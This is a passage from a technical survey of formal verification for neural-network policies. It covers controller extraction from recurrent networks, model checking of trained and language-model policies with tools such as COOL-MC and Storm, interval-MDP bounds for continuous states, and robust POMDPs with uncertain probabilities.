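The random choice of a node makes this training difficult. Neural networks learn by measuring how a small change in each weight would affect the result, but a small change usually leaves the chosen node the same. During training, Lexpop therefore replaces the choice with a smooth approximation, the *Gumbel softmax*:

$$m = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{\ell + g}{\tau}\right).$$

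Here $\ell$ contains a score for each node, $g$ is random noise, and the softmax turns the results into positive weights that add up to 1. When the temperature $\tau$ is high, the weight spreads over several nodes. As $\tau$ approaches 0, almost all the weight falls on a single node, and the scores determine how likely each node is to receive it. Lexpop gradually lowers $\tau$ during training, so by the end the surrogate behaves almost like a finite-state controller.

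Lexpop then gives the surrogate every combination of node and observation and copies the two sets of probabilities into the controller's tables. Finally, it removes any nodes the controller can never reach. The user can add one node at a time, whereas each extra unit in a quantised bottleneck triples the possible number of nodes. The surrogate can also learn random memory updates.

### Extract, check, then add memory or retrain

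An extracted controller may fail its check because extraction lost something important or because the network was poor to begin with. Carr and his co-authors developed a way to decide which is more likely. In an early version, described in *Counterexample-Guided Strategy Improvement for POMDPs Using Recurrent Neural Networks* (Carr, Jansen and colleagues, 2019), they took only the choice of actions from the network. They wrote the memory-update rule by hand, for example having the controller change nodes whenever an observation was repeated.

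A year later, *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (Carr, Jansen and Topcu) used the quantised bottleneck to extract the memory as well. On a 25 × 25 grid, this reduced the expected cost of reaching the goal from 531 to 35. In the smallest mazes, the handwritten rule was still slightly better because its designers already knew what the agent had to remember.

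The 2021 version by Carr and colleagues first computes a good policy for an agent that sees the full state. It then records what this agent would observe and do, and trains the network to predict the actions from the observations. This is quick, but the training data never show why gathering information is useful. In the two-door problem, an agent that sees the hazard opens the safe door immediately, so the data would contain no sensor readings. Carr and colleagues had the same problem in RockSample, where a rover can check whether a rock is valuable before drilling. They had to make the agent check nearby rocks at random during training, and the resulting controllers were still worse than those from a conventional planner.

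After this initial training, the method repeats the following steps.

1. Extract a controller and combine it with the POMDP to form the induced Markov chain.
2. Check the chain, and stop if it meets the requirement.
3. Otherwise, use the probabilities from the check to find the *critical* pairs of node and environment state, from which the controller is too likely to fail. These pairs are the counterexample.
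4. Measure how random the controller's choices are at the critical pairs.
5. If the choices are mostly decided, allow more memory and extract again. If they are close to random, train the network on new data and then extract again.

The measure of randomness in step 4 is *entropy*. For a distribution $\mu$ over the available actions $A$, it is

$$H(\mu) = -\sum_{a \in A} \mu(a)\,\log_{|A|}\mu(a),$$

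which is 0 if one action is certain and 1 if all are equally likely. The method averages this value over the critical pairs and compares it with a threshold, which the paper sets to 0.5 in its example.

In that example, an agent starts in one of three states that look the same and must reach a target with probability at least 0.9. A one-node controller that always chooses "up" succeeds from only one of these states, so its probability of success is 1/3. Its entropy at the critical pairs is 0, so the method adds memory. A two-node controller that alternates between "up" and "down" meets the requirement.

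High entropy suggests that the network had little or no training data for the situations in which it occurs. The experiments partly support this, since the entropy at critical pairs fell as the network received more training data. But when a controller has too little memory, a random choice can be the best one available. Following the rule would then lead to more training when the controller needs more nodes.

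To create new training data, the method looks for better actions at the critical states. For each observation, it chooses action probabilities that maximise the lowest chance of success among all states with that observation. It uses the values from the last check to estimate what happens afterwards. Before the first reading in the two-door problem, opening the right-hand door succeeds with probability 1 or 0, depending on where the hazard is. Choosing a door at random succeeds half the time. If the current controller has a 0.85 probability of opening the correct door after a reading, the best choice is to read. New runs start from the critical pairs and follow the improved choices, so they would contain the readings missing from the original data.

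The method may fail to find a controller that passes. The researchers always ran ten rounds, and the controllers rarely improved much after the eighth.

### The results from 2021

The main test was the navigation problem with a moving obstacle. On the 4 × 4 grid, the extracted controller succeeded with probability 0.92. PRISM-POMDP, an extension of PRISM that searches for policies, reached 0.93, the lower end of the range it computed. PRISM-POMDP took 1,035 seconds, compared with 160 for the extraction method, and ran out of memory on the 5 × 5 grid.

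The largest grid the extraction method could handle was 30 × 30, with about four million states. The method reached 0.97 on this grid in roughly 17 hours, using a network the researchers had trained on runs from a 10 × 10 grid with the same observations and actions.

On the 5 × 5 grid, verification took 2.2 of the 312 seconds (0.7%). Training took 66%, and extracting the controller and putting it into the model took 26%. On larger grids, extraction and verification take a larger share.

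Carr and colleagues describe their controllers as within 2% of the optimum, but some of their results are further from it. On the 3 × 3 navigation grid, the extracted controller reached 0.80 and PRISM-POMDP reached 0.84. In a delivery task on a slippery 4 × 4 grid, the values were 0.80 and 0.90. The method was most useful for models that were too large for the other tools of the time, and the optimum for those models was unknown. SAYNT, which combines a search over controllers with belief exploration, did not yet exist.

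### Lexpop compared with SAYNT

Hudák and colleagues trained their networks under partial information with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. Training took about 23 minutes per model, and extraction took another two to eight minutes. SAYNT had 30 minutes to find a controller for each model. In the table, higher values are better. The values below 1 in the last two rows are probabilities, and the others are rewards or negative costs.

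| Model | States | SAYNT | Network (simulated) | Controller from Alergia | Controller from surrogate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| maze-10 | 4,800 | 8.59 | 8.86 | 8.52 | 8.54 |
| rocks-16 | 11,000 | −36.91 | −48.17 | −51.49 | −48.70 |
| network-5-10-8 | 117,000 | −16.12 | −12.56 | −13.76 | −12.71 |
| evade-n17 | 314,000 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| drone-2-8-1 | 520,000 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

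The Lexpop values are averages over the middle half of ten training runs. Storm computed each controller's value in the model, whereas the network values are estimates from simulation.

Lexpop's advantage is clearest on the large models. On evade-n17, its controllers succeed with probability 0.84 to 0.85, compared with 0.58 for SAYNT, which mostly relied on its initial memoryless policy on models of this size. On rocks-16, however, SAYNT does much better, scoring −36.91 compared with −48.70 for the surrogate method. Extraction explains little of that difference, because the network scored only −48.17 before extraction. On the drone problem, by contrast, extraction lowered the probability of success from 0.61 to 0.58.

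All the surrogate controllers had three nodes because the researchers set that limit in advance. Three nodes were enough to come close to the network's performance on most of these models, but the results don't show whether fewer would also have been enough. The researchers could not get the 2021 method to run, so they did not compare against it directly. Lexpop can also train controllers for whole families of models, but extraction sometimes loses more performance there.

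### What the check has verified

Storm's result applies to the extracted controller. Carr and colleagues state that its guarantees "do not directly carry over" to the network. Chakraborty and colleagues go further, writing that extraction from recurrent networks provides no formal guarantees. That is true of the network, but a controller that passes the check has the same guarantee however it was produced.

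The extracted controller may imitate a slightly different policy from the one the developers trained. During training, Hudák and colleagues let the Lexpop networks choose actions that were unavailable in the current state, and the simulator replaced these with random available ones. For extraction, they instead removed unavailable actions from the network's choices, which slightly affected performance.

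Two policies can have similar values but behave differently, for example by failing equally often in completely different situations. To transfer a guarantee from the controller to the network, a developer needs to know how often the two choose different actions.

After a given history, suppose the network chooses action $a$ with probability $\pi(a)$ and the controller with probability $\kappa(a)$. It is possible to link their random draws so that they choose different actions with probability only

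$$d = \frac12 \sum_a |\pi(a) - \kappa(a)|.$$

Now imagine both policies running in identical copies of the environment, with the same random events. Until their actions first differ, they have the same history. Let $e$ be the average of $d$ over the first $H$ steps of the controller's runs. The probability that the first difference occurs at a particular step is at most the average of $d$ at that step, and adding these averages over all $H$ steps gives $He$. Anything can happen after the first difference, but runs without one have the same outcome. For any outcome that $H$ steps decide, therefore,

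$$|\Pr(\text{outcome with network}) - \Pr(\text{outcome with controller})| \le He.$$

If $e = 0.001$ and $H = 200$, the two probabilities may differ by as much as 0.2. Verifying that the controller fails with probability 0.05 would then guarantee only that the network fails with probability at most 0.25. The actual difference can be almost as large as the bound allows. For example, if the controller never makes a fatal mistake but the network makes one with probability 0.001 at every step, the network fails within 200 steps with probability 0.18. The bound gives no guarantee for requirements with no time limit.

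A gap of at most 0.01 over 200 steps requires $e$ to be at most 0.00005, or one difference in 20,000 steps. Since the network has no finite chain to check, the developer has to estimate $e$ from simulated runs, which makes the verified guarantee a statistical claim when it is applied to the network.

It can be better to count whole runs in which the two policies ever differ. The toy network and its three-node controller differ in about 1.4% of runs, so the network's error is within 0.014 of the controller's 0.0302 and stays below 0.05. This calculation was possible only because the toy network's memory follows a simple formula. For a real network, the developer would again need simulation.

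The comparison helps less when failures are rarer. If the policies agree throughout 3,000 runs, the developer can conclude with 95% confidence that their failure probabilities differ by less than about 0.001. When the controller's verified failure probability is 0.0302, this is more precise than counting the network's failures in 3,000 runs, which would leave a margin of error of about 0.006. But if failures are so rare that the network completes 3,000 runs without one, the developer can conclude with the same confidence that its failure probability is below about 0.001, without using a controller or model checker.

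### Deploying the controller instead

The developer can avoid the transfer problem by using the network only to find a good controller, then deploying that controller instead of the network. In the method by Chakraborty and colleagues, the controller that passes may differ from the planner's policy, because learning stops as soon as a controller meets the requirement. This difference is harmless if the agent will use the controller itself. To verify an existing system, someone would also have to show that the learned controller matched that system.

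Extraction usually reduces performance somewhat. In the Lexpop tests, the drop ranged from almost nothing on evade-n17 to three percentage points on the drone problem. But the extracted controller needs only a table lookup at each step, which makes it suitable for devices with little computing power.

A controller with few nodes can still have a very large table. The evade-n17 model has about 158,000 observations, so a three-node controller has about 474,000 combinations of node and observation. That table is too long for a person to read through, unlike the one for the two-door problem.

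### Table entries that no run reached

The table's size also makes it hard to sample. Hudák and colleagues recorded about a million steps for each extraction, which on evade-n17 is roughly two steps per table entry. Since some situations are much more common than others, many entries probably had no data. Even in a smaller problem, an entry that the agent needs once in ten million steps would be missing from a sample of this size about nine times out of ten.

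The extraction methods fill these gaps differently. Lexpop's surrogate gives an output for every combination of node and observation, including those absent from the data. In the learning method by Chakraborty and colleagues, the learner can query the planner about any history that is possible in the model, and it marks impossible ones as "don't care". A table built only from recorded transitions, such as the memory-update table in the 2021 method, needs a default for transitions that never occurred, such as staying in the same node.

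The controller's guarantee holds even if one of these entries is a poor guess. The model checker follows every transition with positive probability, including those that never occurred in the sample, so the computed probability includes the effect of the guess. If the guess causes many failures, the affected pairs appear in the counterexample. It remains unknown whether the network would have done the same in those situations.

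Leaving an entry empty is more dangerous. If the modelling program ends the run there, the agent can never reach a bad state from that point, and the controller looks safer than it is. The deployed program still has to do something when it reaches that entry, so the model that Storm checks must include its default action.

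## Checking a trained network directly, without extracting a controller

A guarantee for an extracted controller does not carry over to the network it imitates. If the network needs no memory, a developer who wants to deploy it can check it without extraction. Building the induced Markov chain requires only the action the policy takes in each state, which a program can get by running the network.

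### Building the chain by querying the network

*COOL-MC* (Gross, Jansen and colleagues, 2022) presents a tool that connects Storm to policies trained by reinforcement learning. The user describes the environment as an MDP, and the tool builds a Markov chain from it, calling the network whenever it needs an action.

1. Put the initial state in a queue.
2. Take a state from the queue, feed its variables to the network and read off the chosen action.
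3. Add the transitions for that action, with the probabilities from the MDP.
4. Put every successor that has not appeared before in the queue, and return to step 2 until the queue is empty.
5. Pass the finished chain to Storm, which checks the property.

Each state enters the queue at most once, so the procedure ends if the environment has finitely many states. It runs the network once per reachable state. A larger network makes each run slower but does not enlarge the system of equations that Storm solves, because the weights do not appear in it.

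COOL-MC never builds states that the policy cannot reach. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* (2026) gives this as one reason to check a trained policy when the full MDP is too large to solve. To study which inputs the network relies on, the researchers removed one input at a time, rebuilt the chain and measured how much the patient's survival probability in the model changed.

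The same procedure works when the network receives only a sensor reading, provided the reading is part of the state. The network is then a memoryless policy for a POMDP. If the network picks an action that the current state does not allow, COOL-MC substitutes the first available action in alphabetical order. The result applies to the deployed program only if that program makes the same substitution.

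### Networks that choose at random

Many training methods produce networks that give a probability for each action. COOL-MC originally followed only the most probable action. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Stochastic Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Gross and Spieker, 2024) extended the construction to every action with positive probability. The network's action probabilities then replace the action table in the product formula for a controller with one memory node.

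They compared the two constructions on simplified versions of video games and on a grid with moving obstacles.

| Query | Likeliest action only | All actions | States in the full MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway: cross the road | 0.7 (123 states) | 0.7 (496 states) | 496 |
| Crazy Climber: ever collide | 0.0 (8,192 states) | 1.0 (40,960 states) | 40,960 |
| Avoidance: collide within 100 steps | 0.84 (625 states) | 0.84 (15,625 states) | 15,625 |

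In Crazy Climber, the shortcut would have certified a policy that is certain to collide. Results can change this much when a game has no time limit, because even a tiny risk eventually leads to a collision if it recurs forever.

The correct construction takes more computation because the usual final layer of such a network, the softmax, gives every action a positive probability, so the policy can reach every state that any policy can reach. In all three rows, the chain has as many states as the full MDP. For Crazy Climber, building and checking the chain took 1,313 seconds instead of 146.

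### Language models as policies

The policy can also be a language model, provided that a program translates in both directions. Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb (2025), in *Verifying Memoryless Sequential Decision-making of Large Language Models*, define the policy as

$$\pi(s) = O(f(I(s))),$$

where $I$ turns the state into a prompt, $f$ is the language model, and $O$ extracts an action from the answer. COOL-MC sends one prompt for each reachable state and builds the chain as before.

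They tested five small open models, with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, on three tasks. In the taxi task, the vehicle must not run out of fuel. In Frozen Lake, an agent must cross a 4 × 4 grid of ice from one corner to the opposite corner while avoiding four holes. It moves in the intended direction only a third of the time and otherwise slips sideways. The table gives the probability of failure and the number of reachable states.

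| Policy | Taxi: out of fuel | Frozen Lake: falls into a hole |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | 0 (6 states) | 0.98 (17 states) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1 (11 states) | 0.97 (17 states) |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1 (11 states) | 0.96 (17 states) |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0 (11 states) | 0.96 (17 states) |
| Mistral 7B | 1 (11 states) | 0 (4 states) |
| Network trained by reinforcement learning | 0 (252 states) | 0.18 (14 states) |

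Some of the zeros are weak evidence of a good policy. Mistral's agent never falls into a hole on Frozen Lake, but it also never reaches the goal, because it visits only four cells and the goal is at least six moves from the start. Its chain has ten transitions, the number it would have if the model always answered "up" and the agent slid along the top row. An analyst should therefore also check the probability of reaching the goal.

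DeepSeek-R1's zero in the taxi task depends partly on the program around the model, because the program substituted a default action for two answers that contained no valid one.

The third task was a simplified stock market, in which a trader must avoid bankruptcy. Llama's policy went bankrupt with probability 0.15, and the policies of both Gemma models and Mistral never did. DeepSeek-R1 did not finish within the five-hour limit. Running the language models took most of the time in these experiments. On Frozen Lake, DeepSeek-R1 took over four hours to answer for 17 states, roughly 15 minutes per state, because it writes out its reasoning before it answers.

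Each result applies to a specific combination of prompt, model and answer parser. If the developer rewords the prompt, updates the model or changes the default action, the policy may choose differently in some state, so the tool has to rebuild the chain. A language model normally draws each word at random, so Gross and colleagues fixed the random seed to get the same answer to the same prompt every time. If the deployed system uses a new seed for each request, the chain does not describe it. The method for random policies would cover this case, but it needs the probability of each action, which their software for running the models did not provide.

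The deployed agent must also start each decision with a fresh prompt. If it keeps earlier messages in the conversation, its answer may depend on them, and the agent is no longer memoryless. For a small task, a developer could avoid most of these conditions by saving the answers and deploying them as a lookup table.

### Networks with weights written by a language model

A language model can also produce the policy in advance and take no part in running it. Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, asked language models to write out every weight of a small neural network, without any training. This is possible because such a network can express simple rules exactly. Its neurons compute $\mathrm{relu}(z) = \max(0,z)$, and for whole numbers the difference

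$$\mathrm{relu}(\mathit{fuel} - 3) - \mathrm{relu}(\mathit{fuel} - 4)$$

is 1 if there are at least 4 units of fuel and 0 otherwise. Another neuron can combine several conditions of this kind, and a large weight on its output then selects the action.

The language model writes the network from the PRISM model and the property. In an optional second step, it edits the weights using states in which the network's action is not optimal. COOL-MC then checks the network's policy. If the property fails, the language model receives the computed probability and some of the network's decisions, and tries again.

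DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each wrote three networks for each of three tasks, with at most two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The task models had 17 states for Frozen Lake, 8,560 for a taxi that must complete two jobs, and 14,551 for the stock market. All 18 networks achieved the best possible probability on the first attempt. On Frozen Lake, the probability of reaching the goal was 0.822. Gross notes that the tasks are public, so the language models' training data may have included them or related policies.

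Networks that succeeded on the checked task did not always succeed on a slightly longer one. When the taxi had to complete three jobs instead of two, which increased the model to 16,496 states, four of the six taxi networks still succeeded with probability 1, but the other two succeeded with probability 0. Those two had behaved perfectly until the second job was done, and the original check covered nothing after that point.

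Another experiment required the taxi to complete two jobs without carrying a passenger on fewer than 4 units of fuel. All six runs produced a network that met this requirement. In one run, the first network met the requirement with probability 1 but chose an optimal action in only 37.9% of states. Editing the weights raised that share to 98.4% but lowered the probability of meeting the requirement to 0. After a failed model check, a further edit restored the probability to 1. The share of optimal actions is a poor guide to whether a network meets the requirement because it counts states that the policy never reaches, and a single bad action in a state that the taxi always visits is enough to fail.

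The language model may write a different network each time someone repeats the experiment, but this does not affect the result for a finished network, because its weights no longer change. Anyone can repeat the check, provided the developer keeps those weights, the way the program feeds state variables to the network, and the rule for unavailable actions. The conditions on prompts, seeds and model versions do not apply here, as they do when a language model makes every decision.

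### Policies with memory, and discarded branches

The construction fails if the policy has memory, because the network may then act differently in the same state. The toy network from the previous section stores a number $h$, which each reading changes to $0.8h + 1$ or $0.8h - 1$. It opens a door when $h$ reaches 1.6 or −1.6. If the hazard is on the left, the network takes another reading after one "left" reading but opens the right door after two, even though the hazard position and the latest reading are the same in both cases.

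A bug in the checking program might reset $h$ to 0 before each query. Then $h$ would be 1 or −1 after every reading, so the network would always choose to read again. The chain would never reach a state where a door is open, and the check would give a probability of 0 for opening the wrong door, although the network actually does so in a few percent of runs.

Adding $h$ to the state makes the chain infinite, but the program can stop after a fixed number of readings and bound the probability of the runs it has not finished. Three equal readings in a row always make the toy network open a door, whatever the value of $h$ before them. Any three readings are equal with probability $0.85^3 + 0.15^3 = 0.6175$, so the probability that the network has not opened a door after 30 readings is at most $0.3825^{10}$, or about 0.00007. Following all runs for 30 readings therefore gives the network's error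 to within 0.0001, without extracting a controller. The tree of runs is large, because at least $2^{15} = 32{,}768$ sequences of 30 readings do not make the network open a door.

*Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) applies the same idea to networks that generate a sequence one token (a word, symbol or part of a word) at a time. Each choice depends on all the tokens generated so far, so the state is that whole sequence. The paper checks the generated output itself, with no environment for it to act on.

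The tree of possible texts is too large to build in full. At each step, the program keeps only tokens with probability of at least 0.5%. It sends the remaining probability to a state called "low probability", along with any branch whose total probability falls below 0.0001. It sends texts that break the rules of the output format to "invalid", and texts that are still incomplete after 20 tokens to "truncated". Kept branches retain their original probabilities.

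Let $P_D$ be a probability in this reduced chain and $P_M$ the corresponding probability for the network. For any property $\varphi$ that only complete, valid texts can have,

$$P_D(\varphi) \;\le\; P_M(\varphi) \;\le\; P_D(\varphi) + P_D(\text{low probability}) + P_D(\text{truncated}).$$

The lower bound holds because every branch in the chain is real and has its true probability. The upper bound assumes that every discarded or unfinished text would have had the property. Invalid texts do not count towards the upper bound, because adding more tokens cannot repair them. If the kept texts with the property have a total probability of 0.90, the discarded texts 0.08 and the unfinished texts 0.01, the true value lies between 0.90 and 0.99.

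They tested this on a small network that plans the steps for manufacturing a part. A version trained on 15% of the data planned every part in the test set correctly, but on average the chain followed complete, valid plans with probability 0.907. The discarded branches made up the other 0.093. A developer would sometimes see these branches when sampling tokens at random, but never when always taking the most likely token. With 70% of the data, that probability rose to 0.974, so the true average lies between 0.974 and 1. These numbers hold for the network's unmodified token probabilities, so raising the sampling temperature, which makes unlikely tokens more common, requires a new check.

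When $\varphi$ is a fault, a lower bound of 0 does not rule it out. One requirement was that shaping steps come before finishing steps. For networks trained on at least 10% of the data, no kept plan violated this order, so the lower bound on the probability of a violation was 0. Spieker and colleagues point out that violations could still be in the discarded branches. The upper bound is more useful here, averaging about 0.155 for the network trained on 10% of the data and 0.026 for the one trained on 70%.

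Exploring further narrows the interval, but slowly. The researchers repeatedly expanded the discarded branches with the highest probabilities. After five rounds on 50 inputs, the median discarded probability fell from 0.027 to 0.021 for the network trained on 70% of the data. It fell only from 0.929 to 0.919 for a network trained on 1%, which spreads its probability over a huge number of unlikely texts.

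A network with 87 million parameters that writes chemical formulas was much harder to check. It chooses among about 2,700 tokens instead of 53, and its chains had 13,150 states on average. For 110 of 200 prompts, the chain contained no chemically valid molecule. This again gives only a lower bound of 0 on the probability of a valid molecule, so the network may still produce one.

### Continuous states

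Positions and speeds take infinitely many values, so a program cannot query the network at every state. It can group states into regions and compute what the network might output anywhere in a region.

*Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2020) directly checks networks that always choose the same action in the same state. The randomness comes from faults that make the machine carry out an action twice with probability 0.2. The program splits each region of states into boxes until it can show that the network chooses one action throughout each box. It then computes a new box that contains every state to which that action could lead. The result is an ordinary MDP in which an imaginary opponent chooses the box that contains the true state. The highest probability of failure in this MDP is an upper bound for the real system. For a pendulum over seven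 time steps, the MDP grew to about 225,000 states.

If the network chooses actions at random, its action probabilities vary even within a small region of states. *Verified Probabilistic Policies for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bacci and Parker, 2022) therefore uses an *interval MDP*, whose transition probabilities can lie anywhere within given ranges. These ranges come from grouping states together, not from uncertainty about the environment.

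To find the intervals, their program computes the lowest and highest score that the network can give each action in the region. Softmax turns scores into probabilities, and an action is most probable when its own score is as high as possible and the others are as low as possible. Suppose the score for braking is between 1 and 2 and the score for accelerating, the only other action, is between 0 and 1. The probability of braking is then at most $e^2/(e^2 + e^0) \approx 0.88$ and at least $e^1/(e^1 + e^1) = 0.5$. If an interval is too wide, the program splits the region and repeats the calculation for each part.

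Solving the interval MDP gives the highest failure probability over every choice of region and every value in the intervals. Bacci and Parker prove that the real failure probability is never higher than this bound, but it may be much lower, because the calculation assumes the worst at every step. Suppose the risk of a fatal action is between 0.001 and 0.02 per step, depending on the exact state. Over seven steps, the bound is $1 - 0.98^7 = 0.13$, even if the agent stays in states where the risk is 0.001 and fails with probability 0.007. The agent would then meet a requirement that the failure probability be at most 0.05, but the bound cannot prove it. If using smaller regions lowered the upper limit on the risk to 0.005 in every state the agent can reach, the bound would fall to 0.034 and prove the requirement.

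The regions also grow from step to step, because each must contain every possible successor. A region counts as failed if even one state in it is unsafe. The shape of the regions therefore matters, as the results for a cruise-control network over seven steps show. "Reuse" means the program saves time by replacing a new region with an earlier one that contains it.

| Shape of regions | Widest interval allowed | Reuse | Bound on collision | Minutes |
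|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.5 | Yes | 0.62 | 29 |
| Octagons | 0.5 | Yes | 0.12 | 30 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | Yes | 0.078 | 60 |
| Octagons | 0.33 | No | 0.031 | 152 |

Only the last of these bounds is low enough to prove a requirement of at most 0.05. The other three leave it undecided, because the method gives no lower bound that could show a violation. For a bouncing ball over 20 steps, rectangles gave a bound of 0.63 on the probability that the ball stops, while octagons with the same settings proved that it does not stop within those steps.

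The time horizon also limits the guarantee. Six, seven and twenty steps were typically the longest horizons that the researchers could check within three hours. In the cruise-control problem, the car starts 3 to 10 metres behind another that travels at 28 m/s. Its own speed is between 26 and 32 m/s, and it can brake at 1 m/s². If it starts 3 metres behind at 32 m/s, it crashes whatever the network does, because even with constant braking it would gain 8 metres in the 4 seconds it needs to match the other car's speed. If the start states include this combination, the bound of 0.031 can hold only because the seven steps end before the crash.

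### Checking one decision or a whole run

Most programs that verify neural networks check one decision at a time. The user specifies a set of inputs and a set of forbidden outputs, and the program tries to prove that no input in the set leads to a forbidden output, or to find one that does. For example, it may prove that a robot never chooses "forward" when its sensors show an obstacle directly ahead, even if the readings are slightly off. *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini, 2026) calls this *step-wise* verification and contrasts it with *multi-step* verification, which covers the policy and its environment over time.

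Step-wise verification needs no model of the environment, handles continuous inputs, and has the most mature tools in the field. The survey could compare many of these tools on shared benchmarks, whereas multi-step methods have no standard ones.

But correct individual decisions do not guarantee a safe run. Suppose a verifier proves that the cruise-control network always brakes when its car is close to the one ahead and gaining on it. The car that starts 3 metres behind at 32 m/s follows this rule at every step and still crashes. The proof covers the decision to brake, but whether braking prevents a crash depends on the speeds, the distance and the brakes.

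A probabilistic guarantee for each step has a related problem. If the chance of a fatal decision is at most 0.0001 at every step, the chance of failure within $H$ steps is at most

$$1 - (1 - 0.0001)^H.$$

If the risk at each step is at most 0.0001, the upper bound on the risk over a whole run stays below 0.05 for up to 512 steps but reaches 0.63 after 10,000. The per-step guarantee therefore cannot establish a limit of 0.05 on a run of 10,000 steps. The run may still meet that limit, because the risk may be far below 0.0001 in most of the states that the agent visits.

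A failed step-wise check can also be a false alarm, since the bad decision may occur only in states the agent never reaches. Two of the taxi networks Gross tested chose an optimal action in only 39% of states but still completed both jobs with probability 1.

In their extraction work, Carr and colleagues check the induced chain of the controller and its environment, which covers whole runs. The overview table in the survey by Marzari and colleagues lists this work as step-wise, which does not fit. Elsewhere, they cite this line of work for properties of whole trajectories.

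They describe recurrent networks as an open problem for direct verification, because a decision depends on both the network's memory and its current input. A step-wise verifier could check all memory values within some range, but many of them may never occur together with the given input. For example, the toy network never opens the right door on a "left" reading that follows a "right" one. A "right" reading leaves $h$ below 0.28, so the next reading brings it to at most 1.23, below the 1.6 needed to open that door. A verifier that allows any $h$ between −1.6 and 1.6 would report a violation at $h = 0.8$, a value that cannot occur at that point. This false alarm cannot arise with an extracted controller, because the product construction contains only combinations of memory node and environment state that some run reaches.

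## Guarantees when the model's probabilities are uncertain

All the checks so far take the model's probabilities as given. In the two-door problem, every result depends on the sensor's accuracy of 0.85, which in practice is an estimate. If the true accuracy is 0.75, the controller that waits for a lead of two readings opens the wrong door with probability 0.10 instead of 0.0302. With a required lead of three, the probability rises from 0.0055 to 0.036.

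The error is $1/(1+(p/q)^k)$, so the guarantee that it is at most 0.05 holds as long as $(p/q)^k$ is at least 19. For $k=2$ this requires an accuracy of at least 0.813, which is less than four percentage points below the assumed value. For $k=3$ an accuracy of 0.727 is enough.

### How to read a guarantee based on test data

Suppose an engineer tests the sensor 1,000 times, independently, and 850 readings are correct. Hoeffding's inequality gives a range of about 0.799 to 0.901 for the true accuracy, with 99% confidence. A less accurate sensor always makes the wrong door more likely, so the worst case is at the lower end of the range. The error there is 0.060 for $k=2$, which exceeds the limit of 0.05, and 0.016 for $k=3$, which meets it.

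The result for $k=3$ combines two different probabilities. The tests produce a misleading range in at most 1% of such test series. If the range is not misleading, the agent opens the wrong door in at most 1.6% of runs. A misleading range affects every run and every copy of the agent that uses this sensor, so running the agent more often does not reduce this risk.

The engineer can look at both results before choosing $k=3$ without reducing the confidence, because if the range contains the true accuracy, the worst cases for all values of $k$ are valid at once. But if the engineer keeps adding tests until some controller passes, and calculates the range as if the number of tests had been fixed in advance, the true confidence is below 99%.

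The range also depends on the statistical method. Hoeffding's inequality is simple but gives wide ranges when the accuracy is far from 0.5. For the same data, the Clopper–Pearson method, which uses the exact distribution of the number of correct readings, gives a range of about 0.819 to 0.878. The worst-case error for $k=2$ is then about 0.047, so this controller passes too.

### Ranges, shared parameters and families of models

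A single unknown accuracy is easy to handle with a formula. Larger models can have thousands of uncertain probabilities, and engineers can describe what they know about them in several ways.

| Description | What the engineer knows | When the unknown values become fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Interval model | A separate range for each transition probability | Usually never; they may change at every step |
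| Parametric region | A range for each parameter, which several transitions may share | At the start |
| Robust POMDP | A set of possible probabilities for a POMDP | Depends on the definition |
| Hidden-model POMDP | A finite list of POMDPs, one of which is the real environment | At the start |

An *interval model* is the simplest to solve. Heck and his co-authors point out that an interval Markov chain can be checked in time polynomial in its size, whereas no comparably fast method is known for parametric regions. But like parameter lifting, an interval model loses the connections between probabilities, so a sensor that appears in a hundred states can have a different accuracy in each.

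A *robust POMDP* allows any set of possible probabilities, including sets of intervals. *Robust Finite-Memory Policy Gradients for Hidden-Model POMDPs* (Galesloot, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2025) introduced a special case, the *hidden-model POMDP*, which is a list of POMDPs that share their states, actions and observations but may have different transition probabilities and rewards. This suits differences that do not form a continuous range, such as several possible positions for an obstacle. A long enough list can also approximate a continuous range.

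### Values that stay fixed and values that change

The literature treats uncertainty as a game between the agent and an imaginary opponent called *nature*, which picks the unknown values that are worst for the agent. Under *static* uncertainty, nature picks them once, before the run. Under *dynamic* uncertainty, it may pick new values at every step.

Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2024), in *Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability*, illustrate the difference between static and dynamic uncertainty with a delivery drone. A dented blade makes the drone drift with an unknown but fixed probability, so static uncertainty is appropriate. Wind changes during the flight, so it requires dynamic uncertainty. In intermediate cases, nature can postpone a choice but must keep to it once made.

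In an MDP where each state and action has its own independent range, the two assumptions give the same value if the run has a time limit or later rewards are discounted. Bovy and colleagues prove that the values can differ in POMDPs. The value can also depend on whether nature sees the agent's latest action before choosing the probabilities. Bovy and colleagues found that earlier algorithms for robust POMDPs had used different assumptions, often without stating them.

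The two-door example shows why partial observation matters. Suppose a technician may have connected the sensor backwards, so that it is right either 85% or 15% of the time. A correctly connected sensor with the hazard on the left gives "left" readings with the same probability as a reversed sensor with the hazard on the right. Any controller that succeeds with probability $s$ under one wiring therefore succeeds with probability at most $1-s$ under the other, so its worst-case success probability is at most 0.5.

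Suppose the agent can first test the sensor on an object whose position it knows. If the wiring is fixed, the agent can identify it from repeated readings and bring its probability of success arbitrarily close to 1. If the wiring may change at every step, the test readings give no information about later ones, and the limit remains 0.5.

A guarantee for a given controller under dynamic uncertainty also holds under static uncertainty, because dynamic uncertainty includes the case where the probabilities never change. The reverse is not true, since a controller that begins by testing its sensor may have a strong guarantee when the fault is fixed but fail when the fault is intermittent.

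### Computing the worst case of a fixed controller

With an interval model, the product construction works as before, except that some transition probabilities are now ranges. Let $v$ be a pair of environment state and memory node, and let $\mathcal{P}(v)$ be the set of distributions over next pairs that the ranges allow. The highest probability of harm, $x_v$, satisfies

$$x_v = \max_{\mu \in \mathcal{P}(v)} \sum_{v'} \mu(v')\,x_{v'}.$$

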